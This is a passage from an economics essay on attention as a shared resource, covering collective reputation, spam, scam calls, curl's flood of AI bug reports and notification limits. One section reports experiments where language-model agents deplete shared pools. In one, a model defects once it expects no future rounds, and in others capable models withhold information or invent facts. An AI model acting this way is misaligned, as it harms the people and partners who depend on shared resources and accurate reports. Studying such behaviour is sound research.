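Here p′(R) is what a slightly better reputation adds to the price, c′(q) is what slightly better quality costs, and r is the rate at which firms discount future earnings. The cost of quality matters more as N grows, because each firm pays the full cost of its own quality but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

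For example, suppose the price equals R, quality q costs q²/2, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Buyers' opinions close about two thirds of any gap within a year if s = 1, and about a tenth if s = 0.1.

| Firms sharing the reputation | Quality if buyers learn quickly (s = 1) | Quality if buyers learn slowly (s = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

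In the middle column, each firm's profit falls from 0.50 with one firm to 0.38 with ten and 0.09 with a hundred. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that each firm expects its rivals' quality to rise and fall with the group's reputation. If each firm instead expects its rivals' quality to stay the same whatever it does, ten firms choose a quality of 0.09 rather than 0.50 when buyers learn quickly.

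Washington's apple growers seem to fit the model. The industry's grades rewarded colour, shape and size but not taste, and an earlier study found that the apples' reputation was still good but declining between 1996 and 1999. The industry persuaded the state legislature to restrict sales of the previous year's apples after 1 October, because old apples sold as fresh hurt every grower. A packing company sued, and in 2002 a judge ruled in its favour.

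The result depends on buyers being unable to trace a product to its maker. Large packers put their own stickers on their apples, so they have their own reputations to protect. Members of a group can also police each other. *Organising Collective Reputation* (2016), which argues that collective reputation is a common-pool resource in Ostrom's sense, describes two groups of Hungarian winemakers who set up their own quality checks. *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation* (Saak, 2012) shows that firms may even earn more by sharing a reputation if they can watch their neighbours' work. The operators of sales agents mostly don't know who else is writing to the office manager, so they can't police each other.

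### Why distrust can last

A shared reputation may also be easier to lose than to rebuild. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, models people whose partners see only part of their record and so also judge them by their group's past behavior. Partners give the more valuable work only to people they expect to be honest. The working-paper version (Tirole, 1993) uses corruption as its main example.

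Suppose cheating becomes unusually tempting for one period. The people who cheated have damaged their records, so they have less to gain from honesty and go on cheating. Newcomers have clean records, but their partners suspect everybody, so they gain little from honesty and cheat too. If people leave the group slowly enough, new cheats replace the old ones and the distrust never ends. A one-period crackdown on cheating does not create lasting trust in the same way. Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example and hopes later work will show how general it is.

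One year of deceptive emails to the office manager could leave honest senders with little reason to stay honest, long after the worst operators had gone.

People ignore messages both when they are too busy and when they have lost trust, so we can't tell from a low response rate which has happened. Once the excess messages stop, people who were only busy catch up and go back to answering as before, while people who have lost trust stay less likely to answer each message for longer. A response rate that falls without a rise in the number of messages is also a sign of lost trust.

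### Spam

The best-known estimate of the cost of unwanted messages comes from *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012), which put the cost of email spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year. It estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, so spam cost society roughly $100 for every dollar it brought in. An earlier version of the paper (Reiley and Rao, 2012) calculated that this ratio was three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of car pollution.

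Spam pays because it costs so little to send. ETCentric's *New Report Measures Societal Cost of Spam and Recommends Solution* cites an estimate that a spammer needs only one buyer in 25,000 recipients. The other recipients have to delete the message unless a filter removes it.

According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), email providers screen out the overwhelming majority of spam before it even reaches the junk folder. But some still gets through. Roughly one in three Americans say they receive scam emails every day, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in Gallagher's *Daily Scams* (2025).

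Spam is a large externality, but it is weaker evidence for the five premises than readers might infer from the $20 billion figure. Most of the cost falls on recipients and the companies that filter their mail, not on other senders, so it doesn't show that the senders exceeded their joint optimum. A large cost also doesn't require many senders. Conversable Economist recounts that worldwide email traffic fell by a third when the authorities took down one big spammer in 2009. A single spammer with no competitors could still have cost the public far more than it earned.

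The estimate also counts money and time, and doesn't measure whether spam made people less willing to read honest mail. It is therefore evidence that spam created a large volume of messages to sort, most of which software now removes, but it is weak evidence about trust. Spam also made email less open, because filtering costs large providers less per message, and Reiley and Rao note that this helped to concentrate email in the hands of a few companies.

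### Calls from unknown numbers

Phone calls provide better evidence on trust, because people can learn almost nothing about a caller from an unknown number. A scammer, a pollster and a hospital receptionist on a new line all rely on the same willingness to answer.

Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025) draws on a survey of 9,397 American adults, of whom 31% said they got a scam call every day and 68% at least once a week, according to the trade site Commsrisk. A February 2026 poll, described in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026), found that about three in ten respondents had themselves lost money or personal information to a scam.

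Pollsters are honest callers who have tracked their response rates for decades. *Telephone Polling On The Decline* (2019) gives the rates for Pew's telephone surveys: 36% in 1997, 28% in 2001, 21% in 2006, 9% from 2012 to 2016 and 6% in 2018. It attributes the decline to the growth of automated surveys and telemarketing.

The dates suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Half of the fall came before 2007, when hardly anyone had a smartphone that could label or block calls. People may also have become busier, less willing to take part in surveys of any kind, or more likely to own a phone that shows who is calling. In *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, Keeter, Hatley and colleagues find that response rates stayed at their low level for four years, and that telephone polls still gave accurate results on many subjects. Pollsters did have to make many more calls for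 each interview.

More recent figures come from companies that sell caller identification and so benefit from alarming results. Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel* surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries, and only 14% said they answer at once when they don't recognize the number. 28% said they reject the call, and 41% said they wait to see whether the caller leaves a message. An earlier Hiya report, described by the trade site Telecompetitor, found that people answered 24% of unidentified calls. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 14%, because it is a share of calls rather than a share of people describing what they do.

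Some of the calls people ignore are legitimate. In Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks*, 82% of Americans said they had ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam, up from 59% in 2024. Truecaller surveyed 1,614 adults online, according to its *80% of Americans Ignore Important Calls Out of Fear of Scams* (2026). In TransUnion's *Five Survey Insights on Consumer Calling Behavior*, 70% of respondents had left a call unanswered over safety or fraud concerns and later learned it was legitimate.

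People may have stopped answering because they got more calls or because they trusted each one less. Researchers at North Carolina State University monitored more than 66,000 phone lines from February 2019 to January 2020 and received 1.48 million unsolicited calls. NC State's *Study Debunks Robocall Myths, Lays Groundwork for Stopping Them* reports that the number of automated calls was not increasing. A decline in answering during that period would suggest that people had lost trust, but none of the surveys covers the same months. Automated texts, however, rose from about 7 billion in 2021 to 19 billion in 2024, according to CBS News, citing the consumer group PIRG.

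Calls that show the caller's name provide better evidence that the lost trust is collective. An earlier Hiya report, described by Apple World Today, found that people answered fewer than half of all calls but 69% of those the phone identified as coming from a legitimate business. The second figure had risen by 16% in six months. People had not turned against phone calls in general. Some of the gap may exist because named businesses often call when the customer expects them to, for example about a delivery.

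A named caller has a reputation separate from the channel's. Winfree and McCluskey's *Collective Reputation and Quality in Online Platforms* (2020) extends their earlier theory in the same way, to buyers who judge a purchase by both the platform's reputation and the seller's. Most automated callers avoid having such a reputation. In The Conversation's *Does ignoring robocalls make them stop?*, the researchers who monitored the phone lines report that over 80% of the calls came from fake numbers. Blocking a number does little if the caller then switches to another.

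They also found that answering or ignoring the calls didn't affect how many more arrived. So a person who stops picking up still gets as many of these calls, and her doctor has a harder time reaching her.

Unknown calls are the most likely example among these cases of a depleted stock of trust. Many people now habitually ignore unknown numbers, and honest callers lose out, though less so if people can identify them. Telecompetitor reports that 34% of the people in Hiya's latest survey trusted phone calls less than they had a year earlier because of scams. But no study here separates the effect of automated calls from that of other changes to telephones since 1997.

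### Alarms on a hospital ward

In hospitals, alarm fatigue means that staff have heard so many false alarms that they respond slowly or not at all. The heart monitor, the drug pump and the prescribing software for one patient may come from three makers, and an AI tool that predicts infections may come from a fourth. Each maker is likely to get more blame for a missed emergency than for a false alarm, so each has a reason to make its product sound early. A nurse who checks a false alarm from the pump has less time for the monitor.

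Hospital alarms only partly resemble an inbox. If the nurse knows which machine is beeping, an unreliable pump needn't reduce trust in the monitor, although it might if the alarms sound alike. The hospital also chose all four products and can change their settings, so it is closer to a single controller. To find out whether false alarms reduce trust or only take up time, a hospital could check how quickly staff respond on a quiet night after a week with many false alarms. Slow responses when staff have nothing else to do would suggest that they no longer believe the alarms.

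### False bug reports

The fullest record of an overloaded review queue comes from curl, a free program that other software uses to move data over the internet. Its developers estimate that it has about thirty billion installations, on devices from phones to ovens. A small team, some of them volunteers, reads reports from outsiders who believe they have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has blogged about the reports in detail.

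From 2019, curl paid a reward for each real vulnerability reported to it. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) describes what happened when chatbots made it easy to write a plausible report. About 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for confident nonsense, and only about 5% of all submissions identified real vulnerabilities. Stenberg recalls that more than 15% did in earlier years.

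Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. The team therefore spent 10 to 80 hours for each vulnerability it found when 15% of reports were real, and 30 to 240 hours when 5% were. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight reports arrived in a single week.

The reporters mostly had no contact with each other, and the project couldn't hold them to account. Public shaming helped a little, but lowering their standing on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, had no effect on someone who could open a new account the following week. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that Stenberg also asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

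The table follows the project's rules and its workload.

| When | Reports arriving | Share that were real vulnerabilities | What curl did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% | Paid rewards, from 2019 |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | Banned some reporters |
| February 2026 | Fewer at first | No figure | Ended rewards and left HackerOne |
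| March to May 2026 | Twice the 2025 rate, reaching more than one a day | 15–16% in April | Returned to HackerOne, without rewards |
| July 2026 | None accepted | None | Closed the inbox for a month |
| November 2026 | 45 from one AI company, plus others | 11% of the 45 | Handled less serious reports in public, from 26 October |

The false reports largely disappeared in the spring of 2026, but it's hard to say why because several possible causes overlapped. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February that submissions had fallen, though some slop was still arriving. The project also changed platforms twice within about a month, while AI models were getting better at finding real flaws. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that Google paused its rewards for open-source bugs because most automated submissions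 were invalid, so other projects may still have the older problem.

### True bug reports

The new reports were nearly all written with AI, and they were good. By late May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). This was worse for the team than the slop had been, and Stenberg later described the new challenge as "much harder: high volume, high quality".

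True reports take longer to handle than false ones, which need no more work once somebody shows they are false. For a true report, Stenberg explains, he has to confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code, and publish an explanation. He was spending nearly all his working days on this, in weeks that had already been about fifty hours long, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

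The reward programme turned up 81 real vulnerabilities between 2019 and July 2025. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts, Stenberg reports the same number for the first eleven months of 2026 alone.

But many of the findings mattered very little. In November Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. One was completely wrong, because the suggested change would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 were real problems, but no user had ever run into most of them. An outside security firm's week-long review in June had a similar yield. It produced 22 issues, and at the time of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026 the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

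The curl team couldn't ignore minor reports. Stenberg points out that if the team refuses to register a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it. Some developers also sell support contracts that oblige them to keep curl secure.

The team also couldn't tell which reports deserved attention before reading them. In the autumn, the same Anthropic scanner found one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A limit on AI reports might have kept out the reports of the 36 minor bugs, but it might also have kept out this one. The same problem arises with unopened mail in the congestion model, although here most of the messages are true.

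Reports also took time that the team could have given to other people. Stenberg writes that they had "sucked all the air out the room", while programmers who had offered new features waited for somebody to review their code. One group of senders left less attention for another, as the first premise requires. Each reporter can gain credit for a finding, but other people have to wait.

The curl team's experience is good evidence that accurate messages can overload the people who receive them. It is less certain that the senders overused the team's time in the strict sense, because nobody has put a value on the reviews and features that the reports displaced. If the trivial findings were worth less than the work they delayed, the senders as a group would have gained by holding them back. Stenberg's description of the November batch suggests that many of the findings were worth less than that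 work.

When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. He calls the poll unscientific, and people with overloaded inboxes were probably the most likely to reply.

### A month with the inbox closed

In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports, though customers with paid contracts still got full service. The pause was close to a direct test of what happens when the reports stop, but it involved only one team and had no comparison group.

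Relief came within days. Stenberg says the developers went back to reviewing other people's code, improved the website and took holidays. He called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while". When it ended, he reported that the team had rested and recovered. This fits a backlog of work and the kind of tiredness that a month off can cure. If the team's willingness to read reports had been badly depleted, its members would probably have come back reluctantly or not at all.

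The pause didn't reduce the supply of reports. Stenberg also serves on the security teams of other projects, and some that had taken no break kept receiving reports throughout July. By October the curl team had 22 vulnerabilities to announce in a single release, and Stenberg wrote that all the main developers felt strained and overloaded. The team then began handling less serious reports in public so outsiders could help assess and fix them. He expected this to spread the work over more people but not reduce it.

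A more hopeful explanation for the flood is that old software contains a large but finite number of mistakes, and AI tools may be finding most of them in a short time. In May, an early scan with Anthropic's Mythos model found only one vulnerability in curl, and Stenberg thought this was partly because earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes. If he is right, the number of reports should eventually fall. But better tools kept finding more through the autumn, and programmers add new mistakes in new code. In October, Stenberg didn't expect the flood to ease for at least several months.

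### Who finds out that the messages have improved

Trust in AI bug reports recovered surprisingly fast. In July 2025 Stenberg complained of "mind-numbing stupidities", but by the autumn of 2026 he objected when other people called the reports slop, because they were usually accurate. In Tirole's model distrust can outlast its cause, but here the distrust lasted about a year.

The likely reason is that the curl team kept checking every report, so its members noticed when the quality improved. In Winfree and McCluskey's terms, the speed of learning, s, was high. It would be low for a person who never answers calls from unknown numbers. If all scam callers stopped calling, her phone would ring less often, but she would have little chance to discover that the remaining calls were honest. People who let unknown callers leave a voicemail would find out sooner.

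Honest senders can slowly win back the office manager's trust if she reads the first line of a stranger's email before deleting it. But if she has her software delete all such emails unseen, they can't win it back, however much they improve.

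## Whether AI agents hold back in shared-resource experiments

Software that tunes a video feed for minutes watched cannot consider what a shopping app loses when people spend those minutes watching. But a language model whose instructions describe a shared resource can work out what happens when everyone takes too much, and it may then take less. The third premise, that each system leaves out its effect on the rest, would be weaker for such agents. Language models acting as sellers sometimes hold back from cutting prices, and several groups of researchers have also tested whether language-model agents hold back from using a resource that can run out.

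### A lake that doubles every month

Most of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what the others caught and talk it over. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit.

The agents can therefore take 50 tons a month, or ten each, indefinitely. If each tries to take 12 a month, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, all of which the agents then take. Each ends up with 32 tons, instead of the 120 it could have taken over a year.

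In two other versions with the same arithmetic, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river that their production pollutes. Each model played each version five times, and a run succeeded if the resource lasted twelve months. GPT-4o, the best of fifteen models, succeeded in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Most of the others used up the resource within a month or two.

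When the researchers removed discussion for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. They also added a line to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specified amount. This made the resource last four months longer on average.

Piatti and colleagues link the improvement to a form of moral reasoning based on the question "What if everybody does that?" But the added line also told the agents the sustainable amount, which the weaker models were bad at calculating, so some of the benefit may have come from that number rather than the moral question.

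### Newer models and tighter supplies

Several later models do better when there is enough for everybody. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four equal agents that could not talk to each other shared a $120 pool that regrew like the lake. Each dollar an agent took earned it 33 cents but cost all four agents 25 cents each, so it gained 8 cents while the other three lost 75 cents between them. Five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-5, still kept the pool going for twelve rounds in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, did so in two runs out of five.

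Restraint is much rarer when supplies are tight. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used the GovSim lake with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. In this version, each of the five agents needed seven units of fish a round to survive. In some runs, they could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The table shows how often a group lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving.

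| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ample | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, if the agents save early | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for all five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the top row could be due to chance once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. With laws and ample fish, five of the eight models succeeded in every run. Mistral Large 3 never succeeded. Its agents hardly ever overfished, so they probably starved because they caught too little.

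*Draining the Energy Commons* shows more precisely when agents stop holding back. Four copies of a model each managed a small electricity producer that had a surplus by day and needed power at night. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared reserve, which regrew like a fish population. They were told to keep their own supply going and warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. They could not communicate.

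When the reserve could regrow by at least 11 kilowatt-hours a round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved it almost perfectly. When it could regrow by only 10 or 9.2, all three ran it down, although they could have avoided this by switching off some less urgent demand. At 9.2, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested players would preserve the reserve if they valued each round 5% less than the one before, so that power ten rounds away counted for about 60% as much as power in the current round. If they valued each round 10% less, that figure fell to 35%, and they ran the reserve down about as far as the language models had. The models therefore acted like impatient players, though poor planning, a weak grasp of regrowth or failed coordination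 could each produce the same pattern. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but made no detectable difference for the other two models.

Patience matters more for trust than in the message game, where nothing carries over to the next day. But even a patient sender has little reason to protect a reputation it shares with a hundred others.

### Agents that don't know the limit

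A shared resource can fail because agents don't know its limit, because they know it and take too much anyway, or because they can't coordinate. The remedies differ, since telling agents the limit would help those that don't know it but do little for those that ignore it.

Much of the failure in GovSim came from models' inability to work out a sustainable amount to take. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models in separate tests how much they would take on their own, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Models that scored better on these tests also kept the resource going longer. In Borah's tests, by contrast, all six models calculated the pool's regrowth almost perfectly.

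In other experiments, the agents are not told the limit. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents ran on six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model received the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Separate code converted that prediction into the probability that the agent would try to use the resource.

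Compared with agents that decided by weighted coin flips, groups that mixed different models and learned from their results overloaded the resource more often when it could serve three agents or fewer, and less often when it could serve more. When it could serve only one, groups in the most elaborate version, where agents also formed factions, overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Seven agents that each had a one-in-seven chance of trying to use it would overload it in about 26%.

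This is weaker evidence that cleverer agents are greedier than the title suggests, because Johnson gave the coin-flippers an unfair advantage by setting their odds to match the capacity. The models were also far too small to reason about restraint. Johnson reports that some agents won up to 84% of rounds while the system failed. But agents also scored a win for staying away from an overloaded resource, so these agents must have won mostly by not using it.

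### Agents that know the limit and take too much anyway

Borah's other games provide the clearest evidence of this. In one, three agents took their shares first. A fourth, the "king", then saw exactly how much remained and could take any amount of it. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini had identified the sustainable amount correctly in every question. But as king, it took an average of 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed almost at once.

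Failed coordination can't explain that choice, because the king moved last and didn't have to guess what the others would do. The choice also wasn't a good one for a selfish player. If the other three leave $84, a king that takes everything earns $28 and ends the game, while one that takes $15 earns about $22 and can do so again next round. In another test, the models nearly always recognized that the sustainable strategy paid more over several rounds.

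GPT-5 succeeded in every run among equals but failed in every run with a king. That result is harder to interpret because the other three agents also took large amounts early on. GPT-4o succeeded in all five runs with a king. It took about $15 a round until the final round, when it took about $75 and explained that it no longer needed to consider sustainability. It had held back because doing so benefited it, and that motive is enough to protect a pool only while the agent expects to need the pool again.

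When Borah limited the fourth agent to the same $30 a round as everyone else, GPT-5 again succeeded in every run. The limit protected the pool but didn't make the fourth agent hold back, since it still took close to the maximum each round.

### Agents that can't coordinate

In Rehm's hardest setting, the lake could not feed all five agents, so a group without savings had to shrink or starve. The agents recognized this and proposed 118 laws that would have immediately removed named members, but they passed only two. Both the named agents and those who would have stayed seldom voted for removal. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the success rate only to 15%, so the vote was not the only obstacle. Extended reasoning and a shared treasury that the agents could draw on each raised it to 27.5%.

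Coordination can also fail when no agent needs to make a sacrifice. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, told groups of three or four agents how many could use a resource at once. An agent scored by using the resource when there was room or by staying away when it was overloaded. If each of four agents flipped a coin to decide, a resource with room for two would be overloaded 31% of the time. Groups of smaller models overloaded the resource in 54% of rounds, and groups of larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 72.5%.

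Mori and Johnson warn that these groups may have differed in ways other than model size. The wording of the instructions had a large effect. When three agents shared a resource with room for one, agents told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89% of rounds, and agents told to be cautious did so in 25%. Mori and Johnson think that agents fail because they reason alike and therefore move together. But the optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, which suggests that they failed because they asked too often.

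Some evidence suggests that more capable models can be worse partners even when their interests coincide. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) instructed agents to maximize the group's revenue, in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by doing so. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that pairs of agents did worse than a single agent on problems that a single agent could solve, because they invented facts and did not ask their partners for missing information.

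Poor coordination can lead to underuse as well as overuse. According to *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents can leave a resource underused after its capacity has grown. If senders were similarly cautious, the office manager would receive fewer messages than she would like to read.

### Groups from different developers

The systems that reach the office manager come from different companies, but most of these experiments use copies of one model. Success among copies may not last when different agents join. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer, told to maximize its own profit, to a group of four GPT-4o agents, and the success rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Reid and colleagues warn of the same problem among companies, because agents told to respect a shared resource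 soon lose out to agents without that instruction.

Models from different developers seem to differ in how readily they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 38 games, but the models played against fixed strategies rather than each other. *Emergence World* (2026) put Claude, OpenAI and Gemini agents into one simulated society of ten and set up single-developer societies for comparison. But its agents earn credits by pitching for grants, so it does not directly test a shared pool.

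Competition for customers could also make restraint less common, if companies copy whichever agents earn the most. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines that kind of selection and cautions that success among copies of a model doesn't show that the model is responding to its incentives. A model that takes a modest share out of habit would pass the GovSim test while fish are plentiful, but it might not take less when they run short.

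### From a lake to an inbox

None of these shared-pool results comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which may plan further ahead. A larger problem is that the experiments give agents information that deployed systems rarely have. GovSim gives each agent the size of the lake's fish stock, how fast it regrows and what the others caught last month. A sales agent can track its own replies and meetings booked, but not how many other messages the office manager has had today or how much patience she has left.

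Even in set-ups that resemble real software, the limit is usually a number. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, five agents that provide images, text, video, code and voice share one server with fixed computing power. A person, unlike a server, has her own interests and can get annoyed or change her mind about a sender. An agent that treated her like such a resource could keep her at her most productive level and still take far more of her time than she would like.

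Many deployed systems also can't reason about the problem in words. A recommender trained on minutes watched, for example, takes no written instructions that could mention other companies. For such systems, the third premise follows from how engineers build them, regardless of how language models behave in a simulated lake.

In one respect, the experiments may be too pessimistic about language-model agents. Rehm's agents starved if they caught too little, whereas a sales agent that decides not to send an email loses only a small chance of a sale. A sales agent might therefore find it easier to hold back, if it had some idea of how full the recipient's inbox was.

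Researchers could test this by having sales agents from several developers write to the same simulated inbox and telling only some of them how many other messages had arrived that day. If the informed agents sent fewer messages, missing information would be part of the problem. If they sent as many, or hurried to write before the others, telling agents about each other would not be enough.

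## Limits, prices and gatekeepers

If sales agents kept writing despite knowing how full the office manager's inbox was, somebody would have to limit what they send or charge them for it. Filters, do-not-call lists and bans work against the second premise by restricting access to her. Charges work against the third, because a sender that pays for the harm it does to others has to take that harm into account. Putting several senders under one controller has a similar effect. No remedy removes the first premise, because her hours are fixed.

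### One controller inside a company

Each department at LinkedIn used to send members its own notifications, and nobody oversaw the total. Social Media Today's *Confused or annoyed by the notifications you're getting from and on LinkedIn?* describes how the company put nearly all notifications under one system, called Air Traffic Controller. Apache Samza's *Air Traffic Controller with Samza at LinkedIn* explains that a department's software now submits a request to this system. The system scores the request with a model of the member's habits, then emails the message, sends it to her phone or drops it. It also merges duplicates, delays messages that would arrive at midnight and limits how many it sends.

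In 2015 LinkedIn said it had cut emails by 40% and complaints had halved, according to The Independent's *LinkedIn responds to complaints about too many emails*. When it announced the new system that November, it said emails had fallen by over 50% and complaints by 65%, Social Media Today reported. On those figures, complaints per email fell by about 30%. People may mind an email less when fewer arrive, or LinkedIn may have cut its most annoying emails first. In 2018 the company credited Air Traffic Controller itself with halving complaints and raising members' engagement by a double-digit percentage.

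These numbers are weak evidence of what a single controller achieves. LinkedIn had already halved its email before it announced the system (The Next Web, *LinkedIn is working harder to send you less email*, 2015). It also had another reason to cut back, since it had agreed to pay $13 million to settle a lawsuit over unwanted messages (Engadget, *LinkedIn promises to send only the messages you'd want to read*, 2015). And it compared itself with its own past, when its membership and app were different. LinkedIn's A/B tests of software that limits email, described in *Email Volume Optimization at LinkedIn* (2016), are better evidence than the totals it publicized.

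Meta's best-known result comes from a test in which Facebook filtered some users' notifications to show only the relevant ones. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group, according to *Evaluating for the long term*. A company that ended the test after a few weeks might have gone back to sending more notifications. The test measured time on Facebook, so it shows that sending fewer notifications benefited Facebook, but some of the extra time probably came from other companies' apps.

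Instagram used to send a daily digest of friends' posts to the people it predicted were most likely to click on it. Meta (2022) found that many of these digests went to people who would have opened the app anyway. Its engineers withheld half of the digests at random to estimate how much each one raised a person's chance of being active. If a digest would raise one person's chance from 89% to 90% and another's from 30% to 40%, the new method favours the second person, even though the old one might have favoured the first. Meta says it then sent substantially fewer digests with no decline in engagement, though it gives no figures.

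Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a penalty for repetition. The software multiplies a notification's score by 1 − w for each way it resembles a recent one, where w is the weight given to that kind of resemblance. With weights of 0.3 for the same author and 0.2 for the same type of post, a notification that repeats both keeps 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of its score. Meta reports that people got significantly fewer notifications and clicked on a larger share of them. That share would rise somewhat even if nobody's behaviour changed, because dropping the least promising notifications raises the average.

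Twitter published more detail. In *Should I send this notification?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that software that considers only the next response will always send, because an unsent notification can't be opened. They built a filter based on the observation that people are more likely to open a notification after opening several in a row, and less likely after ignoring several. They couldn't tell how much of this pattern the notifications caused, so they tried different assumptions in a 33-day randomized test. The table compares three versions of the filter with Twitter's usual rules.

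| Version | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Filter assuming 20% of the pattern is causal, limit raised by two | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Filter assuming 40% is causal, usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

Without a filter, Twitter sent nearly 17% more notifications, but the total number people opened rose only about 3%. The number of daily users still rose, so a company that judged by daily users alone would have removed the filter. A month-long test may also be too short. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that when social media companies change how they rank content, the effect on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size.

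The message game predicts that a company loses if it restrains itself alone. Suppose two companies each have five teams that send messages independently. The teams send about eleven messages in total, and each company earns about 6. If only one company puts its teams under a single controller, it sends fewer messages, the other company's teams send more, and the restrained company's earnings fall to about 3. If both companies use a single controller, each earns 16.

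Meta and Twitter report that sending fewer alerts did them little or no harm. The most likely explanation is that people judge an app's alerts mainly by its earlier ones, and can turn off one app's alerts while leaving others on. If so, each company bears much of the damage from its own excess alerts and has good reason to cut them. None of these results measures how much one company's messages hurt another's, and Instagram has no reason to make its controller measure this.

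### Gatekeepers over separate companies

Facebook once faced this problem with thousands of independent senders. It opened its site to other companies' apps in May 2007, and a year later there were more than 30,000. At first an app could send almost unlimited invitations and notifications to its users' friends, and many did.

Claussen, Kretschmer and Mayrhofer, in *The effects of rewarding user engagement*, studied a rule that Facebook introduced in February 2008. Until then, every app could send the same number of notifications per user. The new rule let apps send more if people clicked on their notifications and made them send fewer if people ignored them. In data on 7,784 apps, new apps had significantly better user ratings after the change. Ratings also became more important for keeping active users, while the number of people who had installed an app became less important.

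The rule applied to every app, so there was no comparison group, and the market was less than a year old and changing fast. The study also didn't measure whether users felt less overloaded. Still, the rule reduced each sender's future access when users ignored its messages, which no app maker could do alone. Its weakness is that a misleading notification can attract many clicks and so earn the sender a larger allowance.

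Browsers and messaging apps now do similar work. Google's Chrome browser withdraws a website's permission to send notifications if the user hasn't interacted with the site recently. People interact with fewer than 1% of notifications, according to Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. 9to5Google reports that in tests, the feature significantly reduced overload with only a minimal change in total clicks, so the blocked sites had gained very little from their alerts. If those alerts had also been crowding out better ones, clicks for the remaining sites might have clearly risen, but Google did not report such a rise.

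Google can also limit disruptive sites to 1,000 messages a minute, according to Android Authority. This caps the total one site can send to all its users, but doesn't help a person who gets one alert from each of sixty sites.

WhatsApp comes closer to limiting the total. *Per-user marketing template message limits*, a notice to businesses updated in June 2026, says WhatsApp may hold back marketing messages from any business when a person seems unlikely to engage with them. The decision depends on how many recent marketing messages the person has read and how many messages they already have from friends, family and businesses. But the limit covers only WhatsApp, so a business that reaches it can send an email instead.

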